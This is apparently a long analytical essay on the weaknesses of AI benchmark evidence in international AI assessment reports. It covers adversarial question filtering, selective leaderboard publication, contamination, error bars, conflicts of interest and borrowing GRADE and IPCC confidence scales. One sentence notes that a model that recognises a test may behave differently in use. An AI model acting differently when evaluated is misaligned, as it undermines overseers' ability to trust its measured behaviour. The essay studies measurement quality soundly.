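Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built *Humanity's Last Exam* by inviting academics and other specialists to submit questions, offering $5,000 for each of the best 50 and $500 for each of the next 500. Before any person reviewed a question, they tested it on several leading models and rejected it if the models answered correctly. A multiple-choice question could go forward only if the models did worse on average than random guessing. After more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions had passed this screening, and reviewers with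 graduate degrees then helped cut these to 2,500.

Models predictably did badly on the questions that were left, with first scores ranging from 2.7% for OpenAI's GPT-4o to 13.4% for o3-mini, which was tested only on the questions without images. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores are "partially by design", and they warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress. The scores were above zero because models' answers vary between attempts, and models sometimes got a question right the second time. The paper has since passed peer review, which doesn't change how the test was filtered. *Nature* published it in January 2026 under another title, according to the references in *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026).

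The UN panel's line for Humanity's Last Exam starts at 8%, the score of OpenAI's o1 in the original paper. The organisers had already removed questions that leading models found easy, so the score doesn't mean that o1 could answer only 8% of expert-level questions in general.

An invented example shows how filtering and replacement together affect a chart. It uses 1,000 questions, ordered from easiest to hardest. The best model answers the first 400 in year 0 and another 100 each year after that. In year 0, researchers make Test A from questions 401 to 600. When a model has solved all of them, they retire Test A and make Test B from questions 601 to 800.

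| Year | Whole collection | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0% | – |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | – |
| 2 | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| 3 | 70% | retired | 50% |
| 4 | 80% | retired | 100% |

The score on the whole collection rises by 10 percentage points a year. The score on each of the two tests rises by 50, because the same 100 newly solved questions make up a tenth of the collection but half of each test. A chart with only Tests A and B would show two lines rising steeply from zero to 100%. The scores would be correct and the models would be improving, but the steepness would mostly reflect how many questions the researchers put in each test and how hard they made them.

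If they had made a test from the last 200 questions instead, its scores would have stayed at zero for all four years. The test would probably never have appeared in a headline chart, because a line that stays at the bottom is as uninteresting as one that stays at the top. Ott and colleagues found that such delays are common. Of the 1,079 series of record scores they sorted by shape, 241 stalled and then suddenly jumped. Someone choosing tests for a chart in 2026 can see which scores have already risen sharply.

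Filtering also makes the models look worse at the start than they are. In the example, the year-0 model gets nothing right on Test A, although it can answer 40% of the whole collection. A policymaker who sees scores on a new, hard benchmark in its first months may underestimate current systems and then, a year or two later, overestimate how fast they are improving.

This doesn't account for all the progress in the UN chart. GPQA Diamond kept the same questions throughout, so its rise can't be due to a change of test. FrontierMath also appears in all three charts, and even the adjusted estimate shows a large gain. But models don't always improve as fast as people expect on tests of this kind. Phan and colleagues thought a model could plausibly exceed 50% by the end of 2025, but the best score in the United Nations panel's figures was still below that in the spring of 2026.

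### Choosing which scores to publish

Developers also influence the charts, because they decide which results become public. The best evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users write a prompt, receive answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to calculate a rating for each model, much like a chess rating.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined about two million of these contests. They found that a few companies could test several unreleased versions of a model on the site and show only the best one on the public leaderboard. Between January and March 2025, they identified 27 such versions from Meta, which was preparing to release Llama 4, and ten from Google, but none from university laboratories.

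To test whether this practice could raise a rating, they entered two identical copies of one of their own models under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They then entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. A company that published only the higher score would have gained several places in both cases, even though the models in the first test were identical.

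The margins of error in the first experiment were about 20 points either way, so chance alone could easily produce a gap of 17. If 20 points is a 95% margin, the ratings of identical copies would scatter around their true value with a standard deviation of about 10 points. The highest rating among 27 copies would then be, on average, about 20 points too high. Meta's versions presumably differed in quality, so picking the best one would give a larger advantage, though part of it would reflect a real difference.

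In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which runs the site, disputed some of the findings. It objected to the claim that private testing could add 100 points, saying that the numbers came from a simulation unrelated to the real site. The objection is partly justified, because Singh and colleagues give a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one part of their paper and about 50 from twenty in another. Their live experiment is therefore better evidence than the simulation. Several of them also work for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise, and they began the study because they thought the site was showing Cohere's model to too few users.

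LMArena also replied that it publishes a score only for the model that a company releases. The software developer Simon Willison found this answer disappointing, since a company can still test dozens of versions and release whichever one did best. He is right that the published score will still tend to be too high, although the rule does ensure that it belongs to a model people can use.

None of the three headline charts uses Chatbot Arena ratings, so that practice did not affect them, but similar choices did. OpenAI had not yet released o3 when it announced the results that Bengio added to the January 2025 edition, so outsiders could not repeat the tests. The UN chart plots the "best published score" at each date, which is the highest of many results from many models. Epoch AI reduces the role of luck by running most models several times and averaging the results, but averaging cannot correct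 for scores that developers decide not to publish.

### Languages and risks outside the charts

The selected tests are also mostly in English. Of the 60 benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues studied, 44 were only in English. The other 16 were less saturated but also 16 months younger on average, which accounts for most of the difference. Humanity's Last Exam requires contributors to write in clear English, even for questions about other languages, such as a sample question about syllables in Biblical Hebrew.

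Both reports discuss this problem in their text. The United Nations panel says that people speak more than 7,000 languages and that AI evaluation covers only a small fraction of them. It adds that models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little digital text. Bengio and colleagues cite a comparison of 83 languages in which models did much worse in those with non-Latin scripts or few digital resources. The charts show none of this, so a minister in Ethiopia who reads in them that the best models answer about 95% of science questions correctly cannot tell how well those models would do in Amharic. A multilingual version of one chart line, with the best and worst languages marked, would take little extra room.

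The charts leave out most of the dangers the reports cover. The 2026 edition has sections on criminal use, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, unreliable systems, loss of human control, jobs and human autonomy. The four tests in its chart cover programming, mathematics and science. Programming skill is somewhat relevant to cyberattacks, and scientific knowledge to weapons, but the tests don't measure how much harm someone could do with a model's help. None of the four shows whether a model can deceive its users or change their political views.

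Benchmark makers sometimes avoid these topics for good reasons. Phan and colleagues prohibited questions about weapons of mass destruction because a public set of such questions with worked solutions could be dangerous. As a result, the first test the UN panel presents excludes one of the subjects that worry governments most. The reports cover these risks with other kinds of evidence, such as experiments and records of incidents, which don't fit on a scale from 0 to 100%. The chart is therefore the wrong part of the report to use as a measure of danger.

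### What hard tests are good for

There is a strong argument for favouring hard, unsaturated tests, because only they can still show which model is better. Suppose two models score 97% and 95% on a test of 200 questions. The gap is only four questions, and its standard error is about 2 percentage points, so the difference could easily be luck. On a harder test of the same length, they might score 45% and 30%. The gap is now 15 points, about three times its standard error, so the first model is almost certainly better at that kind of question.

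This is what researchers and developers mainly want to know, and it justifies much of Epoch AI's selection. Policymakers often want to know whether AI can do a certain thing at all, and a saturated test can be very good evidence that it can. Akhtar and colleagues point out that when a test measures the skill it is meant to, saturation may simply mean that models have mastered that skill. If every leading model passed a sound test of how to make a dangerous pathogen, the result would be extremely important to a government, though useless for ranking the models. The chart in an assessment report should therefore keep some of the lines that have reached the top, as the UN panel did with GPQA Diamond.

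A composite index offers another way to avoid depending on three or four tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from 59 benchmarks and covers 264 models, according to Epoch AI. It resembles the scoring of school examinations, where a board has to compare pupils who sat papers of different difficulty. In the standard formula for such scales, a model of capability *c* taking a test of difficulty *d* can expect a score of

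1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*c* − *d*))),

where *a* describes how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. A computer estimates all these values together from the published scores. It can do so because many models have taken several of the same tests.

Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 on this scale and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. If an easy test had a difficulty of 120 and a hard one a difficulty of 150, both with *a* equal to 0.1, the formula would give a model at 130 a score of 73% on the easy test and 12% on the hard one. A model at 150 would score 95% and 50%. The same 20-point improvement on the index would therefore raise the score by 22 percentage points on one test and 38 on the other. Because the index is calculated backwards from the scores, both rises can be counted as the same progress, which largely removes the distortion caused by replacing old tests with new ones.

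Epoch AI's index needs tests of every level of difficulty, so it includes older benchmarks that had long since stopped getting much attention. For 14 of the 59 benchmarks, including MMLU, Epoch AI relies on scores that developers reported themselves. It admits that companies may have picked flattering scores, and tries to offset this with its own tests and independent leaderboards. It uses each model's highest score from any setting because it wants to know what the model can do at its best.

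An index still depends on which benchmarks go into it. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are "diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated, and widely used", and its list leans towards programming, mathematics, puzzles and office work. The list has some tests of hacking, such as Cybench, but no well-known test of persuasion, deception or help with weapons. A model that is exceptionally good at one dangerous task and mediocre at everything else would get a low rating. Past values can also change when Epoch AI adds new results, so a report would have to include the date its values were retrieved.

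The index's values are also hard to interpret. Epoch AI writes that a single value means nothing without others to compare it with, so it would not help much to tell a minister that the best model has reached 155. When it launched the index, the group said that a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of software task that an AI agent could complete, as measured by METR. That comparison helps a good deal, but it explains the index using one of the benchmarks that went into it.

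## What makes one benchmark result stronger evidence than another?

A composite index can correct for the difficulty of its tests, but not for scores that are wrong or irrelevant. Anyone choosing benchmark evidence therefore also has to judge individual results.

BetterBench, a 2024 paper by Anka Reuel and colleagues, listed 46 good practices for designing, documenting and maintaining a benchmark, and rated 24 well-known benchmarks against them. Most lacked tests of statistical significance, and most were hard for outsiders to replicate. MMLU got the lowest rating, well below GPQA. These ratings are now mainly of historical interest, although the capabilities section of the 2026 International AI Safety Report still opens with an MMLU score.

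*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 that criticise benchmarks, more than half of them from 2023 or later. The reviewers work for the European Commission, and the EU's AI Act uses benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk. They sort the complaints into nine groups, which range from poor documentation of the data to commercial pressure and the gaming of results. They started with well-cited critiques and followed the citations in both directions, keeping only works mainly about the shortcomings of benchmarks. Their review is therefore a good catalogue of what can go wrong, but it can't show how often these problems occur.

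*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the better source for frequencies because it started from the benchmarks themselves. Twenty-nine experts read 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks, selected from 46,114 papers at six leading conferences. Only 16.0% of the 445 papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, and 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure. These percentages depend somewhat on the reader. When two experts read the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

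The sample in the largest review of benchmark quality also ends in 2024 and covers only those six conferences, so it leaves out all three tests in the UN panel's chart. GPQA was published at another conference, FrontierMath was released as a preprint, and Humanity's Last Exam came out in 2025.

### Does the test measure the ability in the claim?

Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability people say it measures. Bean and colleagues tie it to the claim a score is supposed to support, so the same test can be valid for one claim and poor for another.

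The AIME mathematics competition, which appears in the January 2025 chart, bans calculators, for example, so its problem setters choose numbers that are easy to handle on paper. Bean and colleagues point out that a model's score on those problems would not predict how well it handles larger numbers. The score is therefore stronger evidence about competition problems than about calculation in general.

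Benchmark results are harder to interpret when the ability being tested is vaguely defined. About 78% of the 445 papers defined the ability they set out to test, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". A model could score 90% on one harmlessness test and 60% on another because the tests define harmlessness differently, without either result being wrong.

One way to check what a test measures is to compare its results with those of other tests. If a new reasoning test ranks twenty models in almost the same order as a vocabulary quiz, but in a quite different order from older reasoning tests, it is probably measuring vocabulary. Only 35% of the papers compared their benchmark with others for a similar ability, and 32% compared it with a human baseline.

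A test can also fail because some of its answers are wrong. Phan and colleagues cite a July 2025 finding by the research group FutureHouse that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam were probably wrong. A model that answers such a question correctly gets no point. Those subjects make up a little under a fifth of the exam, so errors on this scale would lower the highest score a knowledgeable model could reach by about five points, even if all the other answers were right. The United Nations panel reports scores on the exam without mentioning the errors.

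### How precise is a score of 95%?

GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions. Its makers could have written 198 others of the same kind, and a model would have scored slightly higher or lower on those. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from a very large pool, which allows an estimate of how far the score might move. For a share *p* of correct answers to *n* questions, the standard error is

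√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.95 × 0.05/198) ≈ 0.0155.

The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 3 percentage points either way, so a score of 95% is compatible with a true ability between 92% and 98%.

Suppose a rival model scores 93%, with a standard error of about 1.8 points. If we treat the two results as independent, the standard error of the gap is √(1.55² + 1.81²), or about 2.4 points, and the margin of error is 4.7 points. The observed gap of 2 points is well within that margin.

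However, the two results aren't independent, because both models answered the same questions. A paired comparison uses this overlap by comparing the models' results on each question. The results in a hypothetical case might divide as follows.

| | Rival right | Rival wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **First model right** | 182 | 6 |
| **First model wrong** | 2 | 8 |

The 182 questions that both models got right and the 8 that both got wrong say nothing about which is better. All the information is in the other 8, which split six to two. The standard error of the gap is now

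√((8/198 − (4/198)²)/198) ≈ 0.014,

and the margin shrinks from 4.7 points to 2.8. That is a large gain in precision for no extra testing, but it is still too wide to separate the models. Even if the rival had missed every question that the first model missed, plus four more, the evidence would be thin. Four tosses of a fair coin all land the same way up one time in eight.

A benchmark result is stronger evidence when it averages several runs. A model can answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, and averaging removes much of that variation. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives figures for models that solve about half of the 164 programming questions in HumanEval. With one unpaired run each, two models must differ by 11 points for the gap to be statistically significant. Either averaging or pairing, which compares the models question by question,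 reduces this to 8 points, and using both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

Assessment authors can make a paired comparison only if someone publishes the models' answers to each question. Company announcements seldom include these answers, but Epoch AI publishes them for most of its tests, so the authors could have made this comparison for GPQA Diamond themselves.

The simple formula can also understate the uncertainty. Some tests have groups of related questions, such as a dozen about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. Miller found that the correct standard error on one reading test was three times the one the simple formula gives. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports Messing's (2026) finding that the standard errors from typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. If that applied to GPQA Diamond,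 the 3-point margin would grow to between 5 and 7.5 points.

None of this undermines the UN panel's main use of the test, because a rise from 36% to 95% is far larger than any of these margins. Precision matters when a report ranks companies or countries by a few points, or treats a small change since the last edition as progress.

### Questions that a model has already seen

A margin of error accounts for chance in which questions were selected, but not for contamination, which is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. A model trained on such data may recall the answers instead of working them out.

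This can happen without any intention to cheat, because developers train models on vast amounts of internet text, where people copy and discuss test questions. Bean and colleagues give the example of GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. When other researchers wrote new problems of the same kind, some models did markedly worse on them, which suggests that the original scores partly reflected memorization. Bean and colleagues also describe a slower version of this problem, in which developers keep the training methods that raise scores on a popular test. Over the years, their models come to suit that test, even if no model ever sees its questions.

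How much should contamination worry someone reading a particular score? If a model has memorised a share *m* of the questions and would get a share *p* of the others right, its score will be

*m* + (1 − *m*)*p*.

Memorisation inflates a middling score much more than one near the top, because a model that would have answered nearly everything correctly gains little from knowing some answers in advance. If the best model on GPQA Diamond had memorised a fifth of the test, its 95% score would correspond to about 94% on questions it hadn't seen. Under the same assumption, the 45% score on Humanity's Last Exam would fall to 31%.

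This calculation assumes that the memorised questions are no harder than the rest. In the worst case, the model memorised only questions it would otherwise have missed, and its score without memorisation would be 75% rather than 95%. That seems unlikely for a whole series of models from competing companies. GPQA's questions and answers have been online since 2023 in a protected file whose password is public, so some leakage is plausible. But leakage alone seems unlikely to explain most of the rise.

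A private test set is the obvious defence against models training on the test questions, and the UN panel notes that test makers increasingly use one. Bean and colleagues recommend holding back some questions for later checks and putting a unique string of characters in the published files so that developers can filter them out of training data. A high score on questions that no developer has seen is better evidence than the same score on a public set. Few of the scores in the assessment reports are identified as coming from a private or a public set.

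### One try, sixteen tries and more time to think

Most published scores measure how often a model is right on a single try, but someone using the model for real work may care more about whether it is right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with tasks most people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

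The benchmark has 136 families of four closely related tasks, 544 in all. Each of 18 models answered every task six times without tools. The Google researchers used these answers to calculate how often a model would get a whole family right on four tries at each task, with all sixteen answers correct. The five best models were right 96 to 98% of the time on a single try. On the stricter measure they averaged 86%, with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra highest at 92%.

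Part of the drop comes from requiring several correct answers in a row. GPT-6.2 Astra, the top model, was right on 97.8% of single tries. If its mistakes had been independent, it would have answered correctly sixteen times in a row only 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). It did much better because its mistakes recur on the same tasks. Its chance of answering a given task correctly four times out of four was 97.5%, almost the same as its chance of answering it correctly once. Asking it the same question again would therefore be a poor way to catch its errors. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from tasks that a model always got wrong and half from answers that varied.

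Kelly and colleagues kept a task only if at least one model from a panel of leading systems had failed it, so the test overrepresents tasks that models find hard, and these percentages don't describe simple tasks in general. Four people attempted the first task in each family and got 91% right on average, below the best models' single-try scores, but they didn't repeat the task sixteen times. The study is good evidence that a single-try score hides repeated failures, but weak evidence that people are more dependable.

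The same study shows how much a model's score can depend on test conditions. Developers let users choose how long a model reasons before it answers. When the researchers changed this setting from low to high, Gemini 4 Carbon's score on the strict measure rose from 63% to 81%. The score rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on visual tasks. A report that gave one score for this model without stating the setting could be off by more than forty points on some kinds of task.

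The 2026 edition by Bengio and colleagues includes a chart of one model's scores rising as it gets more computing time, but it doesn't give the settings behind its MMLU and GPQA scores. Readers would have to look for those in the companies' own documents.

### Who paid for the test?

In November 2024 Epoch AI presented FrontierMath as a set of problems that would stay out of training data because they were unpublished. The first version of its paper did not mention OpenAI. On 20 December OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25% of the problems, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch AI revised the paper at about the same time to acknowledge OpenAI's support.

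Hardly anyone noticed OpenAI's funding until January 2025, when a contractor for Epoch AI wrote on the forum LessWrong that many of the mathematicians who supplied problems had not known about it. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch AI's founders, replied that the group had made a mistake in not being more open. Its contract had prevented it from disclosing the arrangement until around the launch of o3. OpenAI had access to the problems and solutions, except for a set of problems that Epoch AI was holding back for its own checks. OpenAI had agreed not to train on the material, but only verbally.

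No evidence has emerged that OpenAI broke the agreement, but even without breaking it, the company could have used its access to the problems to see which of its methods worked on them. When Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. That figure isn't directly comparable to OpenAI's, because OpenAI had probably given its model more computing time, the released model was a different version, and the set of problems had changed. In December 2024, though, the only available figure came from a company that had paid for the test, had seen most of the answers and was about to sell the model.

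A score is stronger evidence when the tester has nothing to gain from it, but complete independence is rare. Google staff wrote and ran Humanity's First Exam and used a Google model to mark the answers. They found two OpenAI models ahead of all of Google's own, which makes it hard to argue that they biased the test in their employer's favour. They also used a rival company's model to check the answers marked wrong, and it flagged only 3% as possibly correct. Assessment authors can look for such checks when no disinterested tester exists.

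By that standard, the FrontierMath scores that Epoch AI measured itself are reasonably good evidence, but OpenAI's first announcement was not. The UN panel reports two FrontierMath figures without mentioning the funding, so its readers can't make that distinction.

### From the test to the workplace

Even an honest and precise score may be weak evidence of how a model will perform when people use it for work. Systems that do well in controlled tests often do worse in real conditions, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". One likely cause is that few tests resemble real work. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks. If a model recognises a test, its score is also harder to interpret, because the model may behave differently in use.

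The best-known evidence for the gap is METR's finding that experienced programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when allowed to use AI tools. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 programmers, who supplied 246 tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without access to AI tools. The programmers expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still thought it had made them 20% faster.

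Random assignment makes this a strong design because it rules out the possibility that people used AI only on the harder tasks. But the sample is small, and the 95% interval runs from 2% to 39% slower, so the slowdown could have been trivial. All the programmers knew their projects extremely well, which left less for an AI tool to contribute.

Bengio and colleagues fairly report the 19% figure alongside the "many studies" that found gains, but they give neither the number of programmers nor the confidence interval. A few pages earlier, they cite the same study for a sentence about large-scale studies in customer service, consulting and writing that "find measurable productivity gains". The study found a loss, was not large and covered none of those fields. The citation is probably a numbering error, but anyone counting the references would count one too many studies in favour of AI.

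In August 2025, METR had an AI agent attempt 18 tasks from the same projects. The agent's code passed the automatic tests 38% of the time, but none of the work that METR's reviewers examined was ready to use. Even the code that passed would have needed another 20 to 30 minutes of a programmer's time, about a third of the time the whole task would have taken without AI. A benchmark that relied on the automatic tests would have counted that code as complete.

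In February 2026, three weeks after the 2026 edition came out, METR reported on a larger experiment with newer tools. Programmers who had also taken part in the first study were now about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits were about 4% faster. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR considered the results unreliable and probably too low, because some programmers refused to work without AI or held back the tasks they most wanted to use it for. METR judged that AI was likely speeding programmers up more than it had a year earlier. The 19% slowdown is therefore a finding about early 2025 and doesn't measure the effect of current tools.

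### Do the reports heed their own warnings?

The 2026 edition opens its capabilities section with a box stating that many common tests are outdated, contaminated or narrow, and that they "provide limited insight into real-world AI performance". The next page cites MMLU and GPQA scores as evidence that AI systems perform at or above the level of human experts. The qualifier "on standardised evaluations" keeps that claim within what the scores can support.

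The chapter on the years to 2030 is less careful. It cites GPQA Diamond as a test on which models outperform PhD-level experts, then says that trends suggest "research-level performance" across specialised sciences within a few years. Choosing among four answers to a question that somebody has already solved is a small part of research. The chapter describes the forecast as uncertain, but doesn't mention that the test measures something other than research performance.

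Bengio and colleagues treat METR's work on task length better. They give the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time as well as the more flattering figure for 50%, and they warn that an 80% success rate is probably too low for many professional uses. Here the limits do change their conclusion, which is that reliable automation of long or complex tasks is not yet feasible. However, in the list of key developments at the front, they write that agents can "reliably complete" some half-hour programming tasks. That claim is based on the same 80% success rate, which means the agent fails one time in five.

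Directly after its chart of scores, the UN report lists six difficulties but doesn't connect any of them to the tests it has just used, although GPQA Diamond, at 95%, is an obvious example of a test that has become too easy. When the report does qualify a particular score, it suggests that the score understates what models can do. For example, it calls the results of two tests of AI research skills a floor, because models have improved since. That is reasonable, but contamination or a poor match with real research could also make the scores too high.

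Elsewhere the panel reports that an AI health assistant sorted patients with 93% accuracy, while a comparable foreign product reached 85%. The panel does not say how many patients were assessed, which a minister would need to know when deciding which product to buy. If each product had assessed 100 separate patients, the margin of error on the 8-point gap would be almost 9 points, so the difference could be luck. With 1,000 patients each, the margin would be under 3 points, and the local product would almost certainly be better.

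The panel also heads its first findings with the statement that AI is advancing faster than the ability to measure it. Yet its later list of areas where it can't draw confident conclusions, which includes jobs, the environment and biological weapons, leaves out the measurement of capabilities. The panel calls the list a set of examples, so the omission may be an oversight. But a government using the list to plan research funding would not learn from it that better tests were needed.

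### How medicine rates its evidence

Doctors face a similar problem when trials differ in quality, and many use the GRADE method (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). An international group began developing it in 2000, and the World Health Organization now uses it for its guidelines. Raters take one outcome at a time, such as deaths from stroke, and rate the certainty of all the evidence about it as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies usually at low. Raters then lower the rating for any of five reasons, and must record which apply. Less often they raise it, for instance when an effect is very large.

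All five reasons have a fairly close counterpart in AI testing.

| Reason to lower the rating | Example from medicine | Counterpart for a benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Patients knew which drug they were taking | The model had seen the questions, or its developer ran the test |
| Indirectness | The trial measured blood pressure instead of strokes | The test used exam questions instead of real work |
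| Imprecision | Too few patients | Too few questions or runs |
| Inconsistency | Trials disagree without a clear reason | Different testers get different scores |
| Publication bias | Companies did not publish failed trials | Developers did not publish poor scores |

GRADE's most useful feature for an AI assessment is that it rates the evidence for a specific claim. For example, the 95% score on GPQA Diamond might be used to support the claim that the best models can answer nearly all multiple-choice science questions of this type. That evidence is direct, the margin of error is small, and several companies' models score near the top. A rater might take off one level for possible contamination and call the certainty moderate. If the claim were that these models can do a scientist's job, the same score would be very indirect evidence. GRADE allows a drop of two levels for serious indirectness,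 which together with the drop for possible contamination would leave the certainty very low.

These ratings assume that a benchmark score starts at "high." GRADE has no rule for this because benchmarks don't compare a treatment with a placebo. The nearest precedent is its approach to diagnostic tests. A well-run study of a test's accuracy can start at "high" but often drops a level because accuracy alone doesn't show that patients will be better off. AI assessors would have to agree on their own starting point. They would also disagree about some deductions, as doctors do, but readers could see where they disagreed.

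METR's first programmer study would start with a high rating because it used random assignment. As evidence that AI tools slow down experienced programmers today, it would lose one level for its wide interval and at least one more because the tools have changed, leaving it at low or very low. A study of real work can therefore rate below an exam score if the exam score supports a modest claim and the study has to support a claim about tools its participants never used.

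## Can the climate panel's confidence scale be applied to benchmark findings?

GRADE rates how well a body of studies supports a claim, but it has no separate rating for how far experts agree and no vocabulary for the probability of an event. The IPCC has both. Its reports use words such as "likely" or "high confidence" only in senses fixed in advance, a practice called calibrated language. AI assessments use many of the same words in their everyday sense.

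The IPCC's confidence ratings would work fairly well for benchmark findings, provided that each rating covers one narrow claim. Its probability terms would suit fewer benchmark findings, because few findings about AI come with a well-founded probability.

### Evidence, agreement and confidence

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) set out the rules that the panel used for its fifth and sixth reports. Before then, each working group could choose among several approaches.

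Authors first rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. Evidence is generally strongest when several independent lines of good research give consistent results. Authors then rate the agreement about the finding as low, medium or high, and use both ratings to judge their confidence in it as very low, low, medium, high or very high. Confidence rises with evidence and agreement, but no formula sets the level, so two teams may reach different levels from the same pair of ratings. Each team has to explain its reasoning in the chapter, in what Mastrandrea and colleagues call a "traceable account".

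Authors give confidence levels only to some findings. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, they report those two ratings without a confidence level. If only one of the two is strong, they assign a confidence level where they can and otherwise report both ratings. They should reserve "low" and "very low" confidence for matters of major concern, and explain why they include such findings. When the evidence is overwhelming, they may state a finding as fact.

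Confidence is different from probability. A casino owner who knows her roulette wheel well can have very high confidence that the probability of red on the next spin is slightly less than half. The IPCC uses a second set of terms for probabilities, which it calls likelihood. The table includes three terms from the panel's 2007 report that authors may still use.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
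| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | above 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so an event with a probability of 95% is "likely" as well as "very likely". Authors with a more exact figure should give it instead of the word. They cannot use "about as likely as not" to mean that nobody knows.

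How much assessors know about a quantity determines which scale they may use. Mastrandrea and colleagues distinguish six situations, and the last column of the table below adds examples from AI.

| What the authors know | What they may report | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Its causes are obscure, or nobody can measure it | Evidence and agreement only | Whether AI use weakens people's independence of mind |
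| Its direction, but not its size | Confidence, if possible | Whether more computing time improves answers to new kinds of problem |
| Its order of magnitude | Confidence, if possible | The cost of training a leading model |
| A range | A probability for the range if possible, otherwise confidence | How quickly AI agents progress to longer tasks |
| The probability of an event | Likelihood, backed by high or very high confidence | Whether a model will pass a certain test by 2030 |
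| A full probability distribution | The distribution or its percentiles, backed by high or very high confidence | The year in which a model will pass it |

Most benchmark findings belong in the first four rows. A survey of forecasters can produce a probability for the fifth, but using the word "likely" would still require high confidence in the survey.

Some of the advice concerns the assessment team's own psychology. Groups tend to converge on one view and become too sure of it, so Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that members each write down their assessment before any discussion. They also warn that a 10% chance of dying sounds worse than a 90% chance of surviving, and recommend giving both figures.

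### Uneven use by the panel's own authors

Climate authors themselves have trouble with the scale. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, surveyed people working on the panel's sixth report and its special reports. Of the physical scientists, 81% said they always or very frequently followed the guidance on confidence, compared with only about half of the engineers and social scientists. One respondent asked, "What is the likelihood that mainstream neoclassic economics is right about things?"

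Janzwood counted the calibrated terms in three special reports from 2018 and 2019 and interviewed 14 people involved in two of them. The physical science working group has long used likelihood terms more than the other groups, because climate models produce numbers. The same pattern appeared within the report on 1.5°C of warming, where 71% of the likelihood terms were in one chapter. That chapter's team included 42% of the report's authors with a background in the physical science group.

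Authors often reported evidence and agreement separately in the chapters but almost never in the summaries for policymakers, where confidence terms made up 79% to 98% of the calibrated language. The summaries also left out nearly all findings with low certainty. One author told Janzwood that governments could rightly ask why a summary mentioned things the authors had low confidence in.

That selection makes a field look more settled than it is, and it would do more damage in AI, where the gaps in knowledge are larger. The UN panel's list of areas where it can't draw confident conclusions is a better model, even though it omits capability measurement.

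Several of Janzwood's interviewees blamed a lack of time for careless use of the terms. Some teams wrote their text first and attached the ratings later, although the rating is supposed to be the result of the assessment. Authors also used "likely" in its ordinary sense without noticing.

### When a finding is both "likely" and of "high confidence"

Climate authors often use both scales in one sentence, and scholars disagree about what the combination means. A much-discussed example concerns climate sensitivity, the eventual warming if carbon dioxide in the air doubles. *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports* (Dethier, 2023) quotes the panel's 2013 report as giving the value as likely between 1.5°C and 4.5°C, with high confidence, and very unlikely above 6°C, with medium confidence.

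Helgeson, Bradley and Hill found a puzzle in this. The report states with high confidence that the probability of a value between 1.5°C and 4.5°C is at least 66%. It follows by arithmetic that the probability of a value above 6°C is at most about a third, so that claim deserves high confidence too. But the report also states, with medium confidence, that this probability is no more than a tenth. It is hard to say which level of confidence applies to warming above 6°C.

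They answered that confidence applies to the probability statement, not the event. The same evidence can justify both high confidence in a wide range and only medium confidence in a narrow one. An author can choose between a narrower range and higher confidence, and tell the reader which they chose.

The experts surveyed by Kause and colleagues did not read the combinations that way. When asked what range of probabilities "likely" conveyed alongside "high confidence", they gave an answer within the official 66–100% only half the time. With "medium confidence", they did so 18% of the time. They seem to have treated medium confidence as a reason to move the probability towards 50%. Kause and colleagues see a conflict with the proposal, since the experts gave wider ranges when confidence was lower. But the proposal compares two statements based on the same evidence, whereas the experts probably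 imagined weaker evidence when they saw "medium". The proposal could still be a sound rule for authors, although even expert readers would need it explained.

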